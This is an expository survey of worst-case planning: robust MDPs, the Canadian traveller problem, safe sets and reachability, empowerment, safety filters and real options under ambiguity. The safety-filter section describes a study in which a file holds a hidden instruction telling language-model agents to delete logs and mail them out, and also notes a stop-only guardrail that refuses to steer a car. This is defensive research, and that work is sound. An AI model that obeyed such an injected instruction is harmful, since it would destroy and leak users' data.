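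**An extra action never lowers the robust value.** If a state gains an action with its own set of distributions and all the other sets stay the same, the new operator T′ maximizes over one more action in that state, so T′v* ≥ Tv* = v*. Since T′ is monotone, applying it repeatedly gives v* ≤ T′v* ≤ T′T′v* and so on. This sequence converges to the new robust value, which is therefore at least v* in every state.

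**A larger uncertainty set never raises the robust value.** If we add distributions to some 𝒫(s, a), the new operator T″ takes a minimum over more distributions, so T″v* ≤ Tv* = v*. Applying T″ repeatedly to v* gives a sequence that never rises and converges to the new robust value, so that value is at most v* in every state.

The factory machine from the opening section shows both effects. Its robust value fell when running it slowly became risky and rose again when the operator could seal it.

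Enlarging the uncertainty set, rectangular or not, cannot raise the agent's optimal worst-case value, because it cannot improve any policy's worst case. Adding an action cannot lower that value if the adversary's other choices stay the same, but in practice new options often change them. For example, a second door gives a house's owner a new action, leaving through it, but also enlarges the uncertainty set elsewhere in the model, because a burglar could enter through it. The owner's worst-case value could therefore rise or fall.

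Neither fact is about how two different states compare. The hub offers the agent more actions than the narrow branch, but it may also give the adversary more choices.

### An adversary that diverts the agent

Suppose that, at the hub only, the adversary can divert the agent with probability up to e to a state worth 0. It always uses the full probability, so the hub is worth (1 − e)M, where M is the largest of the k rewards. The narrow branch's reward is uniform, so the chance that it falls below any number x between 0 and 1 is x. The share of draws for which the hub is better is therefore the average of (1 − e)M, which is

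(1 − e) k/(k + 1)

With three exits, this share drops below one half once e exceeds 1/3. For general k the threshold is (k − 1)/(2k), which approaches one half as k grows. If the adversary can divert the agent half the time, the narrow branch is better for most draws no matter how many exits the hub has.

This result depends on the hub being the riskier branch. If the adversary can also divert the agent on the narrow branch with probability f, where f is no larger than e, the hub is better for (1 − e)/(1 − f) times k/(k + 1) of draws. A contamination set of the same size everywhere makes the two risks equal, so the share returns to k/(k + 1). The share is also k/(k + 1) under a KL ball, which leaves deterministic exits unchanged.

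How bad the diversion is also matters. If the rewards were uniform between 10 and 11 and the adversary could still send the agent to a state worth 0, a diversion probability of only 10% would make the hub worth at most 9.9, so the narrow branch would be better for every draw.

### An adversary that closes exits

Now suppose that the adversary cannot divert the agent but can close b of the hub's exits, and that the agent sees which ones when it arrives. The adversary closes the b most valuable exits, leaving the agent with the (b + 1)-th best. The hub is still the better branch if at least b + 1 of its rewards exceed the reward on the narrow branch. That reward is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the overall ranking, and in k − b of those places it has at least b + 1 hub rewards above it. The share is therefore

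(k − b)/(k + 1)

The formula depends only on how the rewards rank, so it holds for any continuous distribution of rewards, not just the uniform one. It assumes that the adversary knows the rewards and closes the best exits. If b exits closed at random, the hub would behave like one with k − b exits and would be better for (k − b)/(k − b + 1) of draws. With three exits and one closure, the hub would be better for two thirds of draws if the closure were random, compared with one half if the adversary chose it.

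So far the narrow branch has stayed open. If the adversary can close any b exits, it can close the narrow branch's only exit and leave the agent there with nothing. The hub still has an open exit when k > b, so it is the better branch for every draw. The table gives the shares for different numbers of exits.

| Adversary's power | 3 exits | 10 exits | 100 exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 91% | 99% |
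| Divert the agent at the hub, e = 0.4 | 45% | 55% | 59% |
| Close one exit at the hub | 50% | 82% | 98% |
| Close one exit anywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Extra exits protect well against a fixed number of closures but little against diversion, because the chance of diversion is the same whichever exit the agent chooses. They also wouldn't help if a flood closed every exit at once. Keeping options open therefore helps most when failures are separate and limited in number.

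The blocking case also shows why counting guaranteed end states one at a time is misleading. If the adversary can close even one exit, it can shut the agent out of any particular end state. But the agent can guarantee reaching some member of any set of more than b end states, since at least one of their exits must remain open. In particular, it can guarantee reaching one of the b + 1 most valuable end states, which is why the hub is worth the (b + 1)-th best reward.

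### What the agent sees before it chooses

A limit on the number of closed exits links the adversary's choices for different actions, so the uncertainty set is not sa-rectangular. One solution is to include the closures in the state. The move to the hub then has one possible successor for each set of exits the adversary might close, and the agent chooses an exit after seeing which successor occurred.

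A modeller might instead replace the uncertainty set with the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it. Grand-Clément proves that this is equivalent to letting the adversary choose each transition after seeing the agent's action. At the hub, the adversary could then close whichever exit the agent picked.

Suppose a hub has three exits, each worth 1. The adversary can close one exit, and the agent gets a single attempt. If the agent sees the closure before choosing, it gets 1. If the adversary commits to a closure that the agent cannot see, the agent can choose an exit at random and get 2/3 on average. If the adversary sees the agent's choice before closing an exit, the agent gets 0. A robust planner might therefore avoid the hub only because the modeller chose, for convenience, an uncertainty set that lets the adversary move last.

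### The Canadian traveller and resilient plans

The best-known version of the blocking problem is the Canadian traveller problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1991. A traveller has a map of a road network, but up to b roads may be blocked, by snow for example, and the traveller discovers a blockage only on reaching one end of the road. *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (Bellitto, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a game between Traveller and Blocker. On an ordinary map, Traveller can guarantee arrival exactly when no b closures could cut the start off from the destination. If roads join all the hub's end states to one destination, and Blocker can close only the hub's k exits, this condition becomes k > b.

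For networks of one-way roads with no loops, Bellitto and colleagues give an efficient way to calculate the best guaranteed travel time. At a junction where every road leads straight to the destination, Blocker uses its i remaining closures on the i shortest roads, so the guaranteed time is that of the (i + 1)-th shortest road. This is the hub's rule applied to travel times instead of rewards. At earlier junctions, the method checks every way of dividing Blocker's closures between the current junction and the rest of the journey.

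The problem becomes much harder when Traveller can turn back, because what Traveller has already seen then matters. In one of Bellitto and colleagues' examples, Blocker has two closures and Traveller meets a blocked road partway through the journey. The right response depends on whether a different road at the start was open. If it was, Traveller should go back and use it; otherwise Blocker has no closures left and Traveller can safely continue. Bellitto and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even with only four closures, so an efficient general method almost certainly does not exist.

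They also study networks such as railways, where each connection exists only at certain times. In one example, Traveller can wait at a station for a single train or move to another station from which b trains leave at the same time, and Blocker can cancel b trains in total. If Traveller learns of cancellations only at departure time, Blocker can defeat either choice. If the first station announces its cancellations in advance, Traveller can always get through, because either the single train is running or Blocker has used one cancellation on it and cannot cancel all b of the others.

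Even when the traveller is certain to arrive, the trip can be much longer than necessary. The competitive ratio compares the distance travelled with the shortest distance for someone who knows all the blockages in advance. Suppose b + 1 separate roads of length 1 lead to the destination, and each could be blocked at the far end. In the worst case the traveller walks b of them out and back before taking the last one, a total distance of 2b + 1, where an informed traveller would have walked 1. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) cites Westphal's proof that no deterministic strategy can guarantee a better ratio on every map. At the hub, the agent avoids this extra distance because it sees the closures before it sets out along an exit.

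Chernyshev and colleagues show that the layout of the map also matters. On grids without holes, where every street has the same length, their strategy achieves a ratio of order √b, and they prove that no deterministic strategy can achieve a better order. The obvious strategy, which follows the shortest route not yet known to be blocked and replans at each blockage, does much worse, with a worst-case ratio of at least (2b + 1)/5 even on square grids. It plans as if no further streets were blocked, and so loses most of the benefit of having many routes available. In their example, the traveller keeps walking along a wall of blocked streets in one direction, while a detour of total length 5 lies open on the other side.

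Fault-tolerant planning gives a similar guarantee for actions that fail. A plan is K-resilient if the agent can still reach its goal, replanning when necessary, as long as no more than K actions fail. If any of the hub's end states satisfies the goal, and a failed exit leaves the agent at the hub, the agent can tolerate k − 1 failures. If a failure instead diverts the agent to a state with no way back, the agent cannot tolerate even one, however large k is.

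### Rosenhead's measure of flexibility

Operational researchers also use "robustness" for a measure of how many options a decision leaves open. *Robustness Analysis* (Rosenhead, 2013) defines the robustness of an initial commitment as the fraction of acceptable options at the planning horizon that are compatible with it.

Suppose the hub's end states are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the narrow branch's end state is worth 0.7, and anything worth at least 0.5 is acceptable. Three end states are acceptable and two lie beyond the hub, so going to the hub has robustness 2/3 and taking the narrow branch has robustness 1/3. Averaged over reward draws with at least one acceptable end state, the hub's robustness is k/(k + 1), the same as its share of wins under known dynamics.

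This ratio counts options that remain possible, so it can differ sharply from what the agent can guarantee. If the adversary can close one exit at the hub, the agent still gets 0.6, which is acceptable. If it can close two, the agent gets only 0.2, although the hub's robustness calculated from the original options is still 2/3. When the adversary can close b exits, a guarantee requires more than b acceptable ones, regardless of how many acceptable options exist elsewhere. The University of Cambridge's *Robustness Analysis* notes that the method also works with several futures. A planner could treat each pattern of closures as a separate future and check whether an acceptable option remains in all of them. This would bring the measure much closer to worst-case planning.

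### Empowerment and the corridor

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choices affect what happens next. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, define it as the channel capacity between the agent's actions A and the resulting state X′:

C(x) = max over distributions of A of [ H(X′ | x) − H(X′ | A, x) ]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is large when many different states may follow, and the second subtracts the variety that remains once the action is fixed. A state with a hundred possible successors but only one action therefore has zero empowerment. Jung and colleagues informally describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states the agent can induce.

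One example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid, with empowerment calculated three steps ahead. Empowerment is generally high in the centre, where the taxi can go in any direction, and low in the corners. It ranges from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (units of natural logarithm), or about 5 to 16 distinguishable successors. It also rises near a waiting passenger, because picking up the passenger gives the taxi another way to change the state.

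The hub has empowerment log k when its k exits work reliably, and the narrow branch has zero. If the environment diverts the agent with probability e, the final state identifies the exit it chose only 1 − e of the time, and the hub's empowerment falls to (1 − e) log k. This is above zero for any e below 1, so an agent that maximised empowerment would still always go to the hub. With three exits and e = 0.5, however, a robust planner would choose the narrow branch for 62.5% of reward draws. Empowerment does not depend on how bad the diversion is, so it is a poor guide to a worst-case planner's choices.

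It also matters whether the agent can react along the way. The standard definition uses open-loop plans, in which the agent commits to a sequence of actions regardless of what happens. In a closed-loop plan, each action can depend on the current state. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) shows the difference with a grid world in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate like those of a chessboard. On half of the cells only left and right are safe, and on the other half only up and down. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner, where it is stuck for a long time. Even a correct move sometimes leaves the agent where it was, so an agent that doesn't observe its state soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on.

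Gregor and colleagues calculated exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. It was highest in the corridor and low in the square, where it fell further as the sequences grew longer. An agent maximising it would therefore stay in the corridor. With closed-loop plans, the agent can check its cell before each move and cross the square safely. The number of places it can reach then grows roughly quadratically with the plan's length, and Gregor and colleagues conclude that such an agent would prefer the open centre. They did not calculate closed-loop empowerment exactly, but an agent they trained learned to travel to different parts of the square.

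They also compared the two kinds of plan in ordinary grids where random pushes moved the agent off course. In a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, the closed-loop agent could reliably reach about 46 distinguishable states and the open-loop agent about 5.

The uncertainty in these experiments is random, so they do not test worst-case planning directly. Robust MDPs normally allow closed-loop policies, so the corridor result is not evidence that robust planners prefer confined places. An agent that watches its position in the dangerous square can avoid the trap forever, even if an adversary decides when its moves fail, so the square is a safe set. But if the adversary could make every move fail, the agent could not guarantee reaching even the next cell.

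## Safe sets and room to manoeuvre

An agent that cannot guarantee reaching any particular state may still be able to guarantee that it avoids failure. In control theory, the safe set contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, whatever the adversary does. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, call a set of states robust controlled invariant if the agent can always act to stay inside it despite disturbances. Any union of such sets is also robust controlled invariant, so there is a largest such set that contains no failed states, and it is the safe set. If failure has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0, the safe set contains exactly the states with robust value zero.

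### Deleting the unsafe states

The standard algorithm, which Rungger and Tabuada credit to Bertsekas, starts with all non-failed states and repeatedly deletes those where no action keeps every possible successor inside:

R₀ = all non-failed states

Rᵢ₊₁ = every state s in Rᵢ that has some action a such that all possible successors of (s, a) lie in Rᵢ

The set Rᵢ contains the states from which the agent can guarantee surviving i more steps. With finitely many states, the deletions eventually stop, and the remaining states form the safe set. The deleted states are what the previous section called the adversary's attractor for failure.

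Suppose the agent is at a whole-number position from 0 to 10 and fails if it leaves that range. At each step it moves by at most 1, and then a disturbance moves it by at most w. If w = 1, every position is safe. An agent at 0, for example, can move to 1, and the disturbance can at worst push it back to 0.

If w = 2, the agent must move to a position between 2 and 8 to be sure of surviving the next push. It can reach that range only from positions 1 to 9, so the first pass deletes 0 and 10. The following passes leave [2, 8], [3, 7], [4, 6] and then nothing. No position is safe forever, but an agent in [4, 6] can guarantee surviving four steps, while an agent at 0 may fail on the next step. A robust planner that discounts the penalty for failure would therefore move toward the middle, where it can delay failure longest.

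A stronger disturbance can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it. In this example, the positions that stay in the set longest as the disturbance grows are those with the most room on both sides. This depends on the disturbance being able to push both ways. If it could push only to the right, by up to 2, the last positions left in the set would be 0 and 1, at the left edge.

When positions are continuous, the algorithm may keep deleting them forever, and stopping early may leave an unsafe set. With w = 2, for example, the algorithm keeps [1, 9] after one pass, although no position in that interval is safe. Rungger and Tabuada therefore require a small extra margin at every pass. Their algorithm then stops after finitely many passes with a safe set, though this set may be smaller than the largest safe set, or even empty.

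In viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within constraints, the safe set without a disturbance is called the viability kernel, and the safe set with one is usually called the discriminating kernel. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, use "discriminating kernel" when the agent sees the current disturbance before acting and "leadership kernel" when it must act first. Rungger and Tabuada use "discriminating kernel" even though their agent acts first. The order of moves matters here, as it does at the hub. If there were only two positions and w = 1, an agent that saw each push before moving could cancel it and stay safe forever, but an agent that moved first could not guarantee surviving a single step.

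### When the only safe place is a refuge

Suppose position 0 has a door to a shelter. The disturbance cannot affect the agent inside, but the agent can never leave. With w = 2, the deletions now leave only the shelter and position 0. The edge was the worst place to be, but it is now the only position outside the shelter from which the agent can guarantee its safety, and the agent must give up all later choices to do so. An agent in the middle cannot guarantee reaching the door, because the disturbance may carry it past.

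If every position had such a door, every position would be safe, and the agent could put off using it. From 1 to 9 it could still make a move certain to keep it inside the range, and it would have to enter the shelter only at 0 or 10. So a refuge can either force an early retreat or let the agent keep acting longer, depending on how easily the agent can reach it.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

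Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set for systems that move continuously, such as aircraft and robots. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game between a controller that steers the system away from a set of failed states and a disturbance that pushes the system towards them. For two aircraft, the failed states might be those in which they are less than five miles apart. The states from which the disturbance can force failure form the backward reachable set, and all other states are safe.

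The method replaces the yes-or-no question of safety with a number. Let h(s) be the distance from state s to failure, negative if the agent has already failed. The value V(s) is the smallest distance that the agent will ever have to accept if it plays as well as possible. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives a discrete-time equation for V without disturbances. Adding a disturbance d that acts after the agent gives

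V(s) = min { h(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) }

where f gives the next state. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. In the example with w = 1, let h be the distance to the nearer edge. V is then 0 at the edges and rises to 4 at positions 4, 5 and 6, so it measures how much room the agent can keep. In continuous time, the equation becomes a partial differential equation.

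Solving it usually requires a grid over all the state variables, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs on a robot's graphics processor in real time. Another option is to approximate V with reinforcement learning, which can handle many more variables but doesn't guarantee an exact solution.

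Grids can also introduce errors. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that existing algorithms for viability kernels may label unsafe states as safe at any finite resolution. Liniger and Lygeros deal with this by treating the grid error as one more disturbance. They tested their method on miniature race cars and found that only about 35% of the grid points on the track belonged to the viability kernel. In simulation, a planner with no safe set averaged 8.77 seconds a lap. Restricting it to the viability kernel on their finer grid cut this to 8.39 seconds, and the version that accounted for grid error took 8.41. The restricted planners were faster because the original often chose the path with the most immediate progress, even when that path had no safe continuation.

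### Exploring with a way back

A learning agent has to try unfamiliar actions, and some of them may be irreversible. Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually undo any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. They want agents to avoid states from which they can't return.

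An exploration policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time can return home with probability at least δ, averaged over its beliefs about the dynamics. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so one algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check efficiently.

The agent needs a single return policy that works well enough across the models it considers possible. In one example, two models are equally likely and each contains a way home, but the routes differ. Setting out would be unsafe because the agent doesn't know which route to take. A list of safe states is also not enough when some risk is acceptable, because an action may be safe to take once but not repeatedly.

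Being able to return is a stronger requirement than being able to survive. In the example with w = 1, every position is safe. But if the agent's home is the positions from 4 to 6, an agent at 3 cannot guarantee getting home, because the disturbance can push it back each time it moves to 4. An agent that had to guarantee its return could therefore never leave home.

The main objection to such constraints is that they can make an agent passive. Moldovan and Abbeel agree that requiring a guarantee that the agent can return is too restrictive in most environments, since some unlucky sequence of events is nearly always possible. They therefore require only that it can return with some minimum probability. If the disturbance in the example were equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the agent could get home from any position with probability 1, so it would be free to explore them all.

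Requiring an agent to keep a safe way back can also help it explore more. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) simulated a rover on Martian terrain with a crater and a hill. Its algorithm requires each step to be safe and to leave a safe way back, and it explored over 80% of the area the rover could safely reach. A version without the return requirement soon got stuck where it had no safe path to its next target. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) likewise expands a set of trusted actions by adding actions after which the agent can return to states it already trusts.

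### Counting viable actions

Another way to measure safety is to count the actions that keep the agent in the safe set. In the example with w = 1, there is one such action at each of 0 and 10, two at each of 1 and 9, and three everywhere else. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) defines a state's safety this way, using volume instead of a count when actions are continuous.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) compares two simple models of a running leg by the volume of their viable state-action pairs. At the top of each hop, the controller chooses the angle at which the leg will land. A straight leg with a linear spring and a jointed leg with a torsional spring had the same viable states, but the jointed leg had 36% more viable pairs. The straight leg had no robustly safe states once errors in the landing angle could exceed 10.75 degrees, while the limit for the jointed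 leg was 20 degrees. Heim and Spröwitz recommend running near the centre of the safe set if disturbances are equally likely in every direction.

However, an agent can have many viable actions but few places to go. In the shelter, every action is viable because none changes anything, so the shelter gets the highest possible score even though its empowerment is zero.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found both kinds of behaviour in agents that receive a bonus for choosing actions at random. An agent that must never fail can randomise only among viable actions, so the bonus encourages it to stay where many actions are viable. In a grid with a cliff, a larger bonus led the agent to take a longer path farther from the edge. When the bonus was its only goal, an agent that started on the right went to the target, an absorbing state where every action was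 harmless, but one that started on the left headed for the far top corner and never reached the target.

They then trained simulated robots without noise and tested them with random errors in their actions. Larger bonuses made the robots more resistant to these errors, but also more conservative. A one-legged hopper moved more slowly, and in some cases learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. They suggest that standing still was arguably the most robust behaviour. The evidence for robustness is empirical and concerns random noise, so it does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

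### Safety filters

A safety filter lets a controller pursue the task and overrides it only when an action could lead to failure. The least restrictive filter allows every action that keeps the system in the safe set. The filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that small model errors can make a predictive filter fail, and add a procedure that steers the system back to states where the filter works.

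Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, built a filter for software agents that use language models to choose their actions. One action, HALT, is available in every state and safely ends the task by handing control to a human. An engineer lists the possible results of each action, and the filter estimates their probabilities from logs, with an uncertainty set around each estimate. The calculation assumes the worst probabilities in that set and the most dangerous choices the filter would permit, so the safety guarantee still holds if someone replaces the language model.

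A filter that permits only HALT always meets the safety requirement, but Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless". Their algorithm forbids one action at a time, giving priority to actions whose removal reduces risk the most and hinders the task the least. They tested a simpler variant in a simulated file system whose logs contained no accidents. A filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact certified that the risk was zero, yet an adversarial controller caused harm every time. The robust filter prevented this by forbidding only 4.2% of state-action pairs.

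The same filter then guarded seven controllers, six of them built on small language models, in 150 episodes each. In 39 of these, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete logs and mail them out. The worst controller caused harm in 84.7% of episodes without the filter, but none of the seven caused harm with it. The largest model completed its task as often with the filter as without it. A smaller model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after the filter blocked a premature action, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, when it chose actions without randomness, always began with a forbidden action and eventually halted.

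Stopping is not always safe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an AI agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle. They trained a guardrail to take over the steering and tested it in a driving simulator. When it guarded other language models, more runs reached the goal than with a guardrail that could only stop. The stopping guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened. When their guardrail drove by itself, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. Its training averaged over possible outcomes instead of assuming the worst one, so it learned a useful recovery policy but not a guaranteed safe set.

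## Waiting and free information when probabilities are unknown

An agent that is safe for now can delay an irreversible choice until it sees what happens. Waiting helps an expected-value planner because the planner can then go ahead in good conditions and hold back in bad ones, and free information never lowers the expected value of its decision. Waiting may be worth much less to a worst-case planner, which can even find it worthwhile to give up some reward to avoid free information.

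Economists have studied the first problem as real options. A firm that may build a factory at any time holds something like a financial option, since it has the right to invest but no obligation to. In the standard theory, more risk makes such a firm wait longer. Replacing risk with ambiguity can lengthen or shorten the wait.

### Recursive multiple priors

Most of these models use a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for decisions that unfold over time. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, take it from earlier work by Epstein and Wang:

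V_t = u(c_t) + β min over q in P_t of E_q[ V_{t+1} ]

Here c_t is what the agent receives at time t, u is its utility function, β is the discount factor, and P_t is a set of probability distributions over what happens in the next period. In each period, the agent finds the worst distribution for the next period only. With u(c_t) as the reward, this is the robust Bellman equation without the maximum over actions.

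One can also write the same utility as a single minimum over a set of priors on entire histories, as long as that set is rectangular. Preferences are dynamically consistent if a plan the agent considers best at the start still looks best as events unfold. Expected-utility preferences have this property exactly when the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Epstein and Schneider (2003) prove that multiple-priors preferences have it exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately.

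### An investor who stops waiting

In Miao and Wang's example, an investor can buy a project for 145 in period 0, 1 or 2. The project is worth 100 in period 0, and its value rises or falls by 50% each period, so it can reach 150 in period 1 and 225 in period 2. The discount factor is 0.2.

If the investor knows that rises and falls are equally likely, we can work backwards. In period 2, the investor buys only at 225, for a gain of 80. In period 1, at 150, buying gives 5 and waiting gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. In period 0, buying loses 45 and waiting gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 0.8, so the investor waits again.

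Now suppose the probability of a rise could be either 1/2 or 1/4. At 150, buying still gives 5, but the worst-case value of waiting is only 0.2 × 0.25 × 80 = 4. The investor therefore buys in period 1, and the opportunity is worth 0.2 × 0.25 × 5 = 0.25 in period 0.

| Probability of a rise | Buy at 150 | Wait at 150 | Value in period 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 1/2 or 1/4 | 5 | 4 | 0.25 |

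The size of the effect depends on the very low discount factor. At 150, waiting is worth 16 times the worst-case probability of a rise, so the investor stops waiting once that probability falls below about 31%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the investor would keep waiting until the probability fell below about 7%.

Miao and Wang prove a general version of the result. If investing ends all uncertainty, a larger set of distributions lowers the value of the opportunity and makes the investor invest no later than they would with a smaller set. This is because the adversary can choose the distribution against the investor only while the investor waits.

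### A firm that waits longer

Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, reach the opposite conclusion about timing. Their firm owns a patent but must build a factory, at an unrecoverable cost I, to earn anything from it. The factory would earn a known profit π₀ this year. Next year it would earn π_b in a boom and π_s in a slump, where π_s < I < π_b. If the probability of a boom is p and the interest rate is r, the two choices are worth

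Build now: π₀ − I + [ p π_b + (1 − p) π_s ] / (1 + r)

Wait: p (π_b − I) / (1 + r)

A firm that waits builds only if there is a boom. If the probability of a boom, p, could lie anywhere in a range, building now and waiting are both worth least at the lowest p.

For example, suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 35 this year, then 160 in a boom or 40 in a slump, and the interest rate is zero. The table compares a firm that knows p is one half with one that faces ambiguity and one that faces more risk.

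| Next year | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom with probability 0.5 | 35 | 30 | Build |
| Boom with probability between 0.3 and 0.7 | 11 | 18 | Wait |
| Boom with probability 0.5, profits of 180 or 20 | 35 | 40 | Wait |

Ambiguity and risk both make the firm wait, but for different reasons. Extra risk raises the value of waiting, because the firm gains from a bigger boom and avoids a deeper slump. Ambiguity lowers the value of both waiting and building, but it lowers the value of building more. The opportunity is therefore worth 40 in the risky case and only 18 in the ambiguous one. An observer who sees only that the firm is waiting can't tell whether it values its options highly or expects little from any of them.

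Nishimura and Ozaki find the same pattern in continuous time. Profit grows at an average rate μ with volatility σ, and the firm considers growth rates as low as μ − κσ, where κ measures the ambiguity. The lowest rate is always the worst case. A higher κ reduces the value of a patent with a factory more than the value of a patent without one.

### Whether acting ends the ambiguity

Miao and Wang attribute the conflict to whether uncertainty remains after the agent invests. In their three-period example, buying at 150 is worth 5 whatever the probability of a rise, so ambiguity lowers only the value of waiting. Nishimura and Ozaki's firm, by contrast, still faces an uncertain year after it builds. In the numerical example, each percentage point off the probability of a boom lowers the value of a firm with a factory by 1.2, but that of a waiting firm by only 0.6. A worst-case planner shifts toward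 the option that loses less value under the worst-case probabilities.

The distinction can reverse the result even on the same tree. Suppose that the project pays its current value as profit in every remaining period, and that it costs 172. At 150 with even odds, buying is worth 150 + 0.2 × 150 − 172 = 8 and waiting is worth 5.3, so the investor buys. If the probability of a rise could be as low as 1/4, buying is worth 0.5 and waiting 2.65, so the investor waits. (Miao and Wang's figure for the project's net present value, −21, adds up the values in this way, although their option values don't.)

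They also prove the reversal in a model with a new draw each period and a contamination set of size ε around the draw's nominal distribution. The agent invests when the current draw exceeds a trigger. As ε rises, the trigger falls if the draw is a single payment received on investing, but rises if the draw is the current profit of a project that lasts forever.

Suppose draws are uniform between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. With a single payment and a cost of 0.5, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 lowers the trigger from 0.76 to 0.75. With permanent profits and a cost of 4.9, the same change raises the trigger from 0.73 to 0.89, and the agent never invests once ε exceeds about 0.13. The second effect is larger because the adversary can reduce every future profit of a project the agent owns, whereas an agent that is still waiting loses only the chance of draws above the trigger.

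In their January 2004 draft, Miao and Wang concluded that an agent facing more ambiguity exercises its option earlier. In the October version, they added the cases in which ambiguity continues.

The same reasoning applies to leaving. A firm that would receive a known payment for closing closes earlier when its future profits are ambiguous. If only the payment is ambiguous, the firm stays open longer. If both are ambiguous, either effect can be larger. In the opening section, for example, the robust planner sealed the factory machine to secure a guaranteed 50. If the sealed machine could earn anything from 0.35 to 0.65 a day, the worst-case value of sealing would be 35. Running the machine slowly is worth about 40, so the planner would keep it running.

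Even a single payoff leaves the investor exposed to ambiguity if it arrives late. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, considers a project that costs 100 and starts to operate some time after the firm pays for it. In her numerical example, the firm discounts at 20% a year, and the project's value grows by an average of 10% a year with 20% volatility. With no delay, a firm that trusts the growth estimate invests when the project is worth about 235, while one that guards against growth as low as −10% invests at about 116. With a five-year delay, her formula gives about 142 for the first firm and 191 for the second. Ambiguity makes the firm wait for a higher value in the delayed case because the project could lose value for five years before it pays anything.

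### Projects with a limited life

*The Worst Case for Real Options* (Trojanowska and Kort, 2010) studies a case between these extremes, in which a firm's project earns an ambiguous stream of profits for only a fixed number of years. Ambiguity about growth lowers the value of waiting, which encourages the firm to invest sooner. It also lowers the present value of the project, which discourages investment. A longer project life strengthens the second effect.

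The next table shows the annual profit at which the firm invests, calculated from their formula with a cost of 100 and the discount rate, estimated growth and volatility from Delaney's example.

| Lowest growth rate considered | 5-year project | 15-year project | Permanent project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no ambiguity) | 60 | 30 | 23 |
| 5% | 47 | 28 | 25 |
| 0% | 43 | 29 | 27 |
| −10% | 45 | 35 | 35 |

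For the permanent project, more ambiguity always raises the trigger, as Nishimura and Ozaki found. For the five-year project, even considerable ambiguity leaves the trigger well below its original level, because slow growth has little time to reduce the profits. For the 15-year project, the trigger falls slightly and then rises as ambiguity increases.

Trojanowska and Kort also calculate how likely the firm is to invest. Ambiguity can raise the chance that it invests soon, but a very ambiguity-averse firm may never invest. With a 15-year project and a starting profit of 20, a firm that considers growth as low as −10% possible has about a 3% chance of ever investing. However, they calculate these probabilities as if the worst-case growth rate were the true one. If profits actually grow at 10% with this volatility, they will eventually pass any trigger, and every firm in the table will invest.

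Chevalier-Roignant, Trigeorgis and colleagues find in *Real options under ambiguity with rare events* that adding rare jumps in a project's value generally raises the investment trigger and the value of waiting, but that high ambiguity alongside the jumps may lower both.

In the models with worked numbers above, an agent that waits sees the latest value or profit but learns nothing about the unknown probabilities. Trojanowska and Kort exclude such learning for technical reasons. If new observations did narrow the agent's uncertainty set, it would have another reason to wait.

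### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before it decides. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains the proof with a table that has a row for each action and a column for each thing the agent might learn. Each entry is the action's expected utility given that evidence. An agent that decides without looking picks the row with the highest average. An agent that looks first can pick the best entry in each column, and the average of those entries is at least as high as the best row average.

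In an example with two urns, one holds only black marbles and the other only white. A fair coin selects an urn, and a bet on black wins 3 if correct and loses 1 otherwise. An agent that bets without knowing which urn was selected expects to gain 1. An agent that learns this first bets only if the urn holds black marbles, and expects to gain 1.5.

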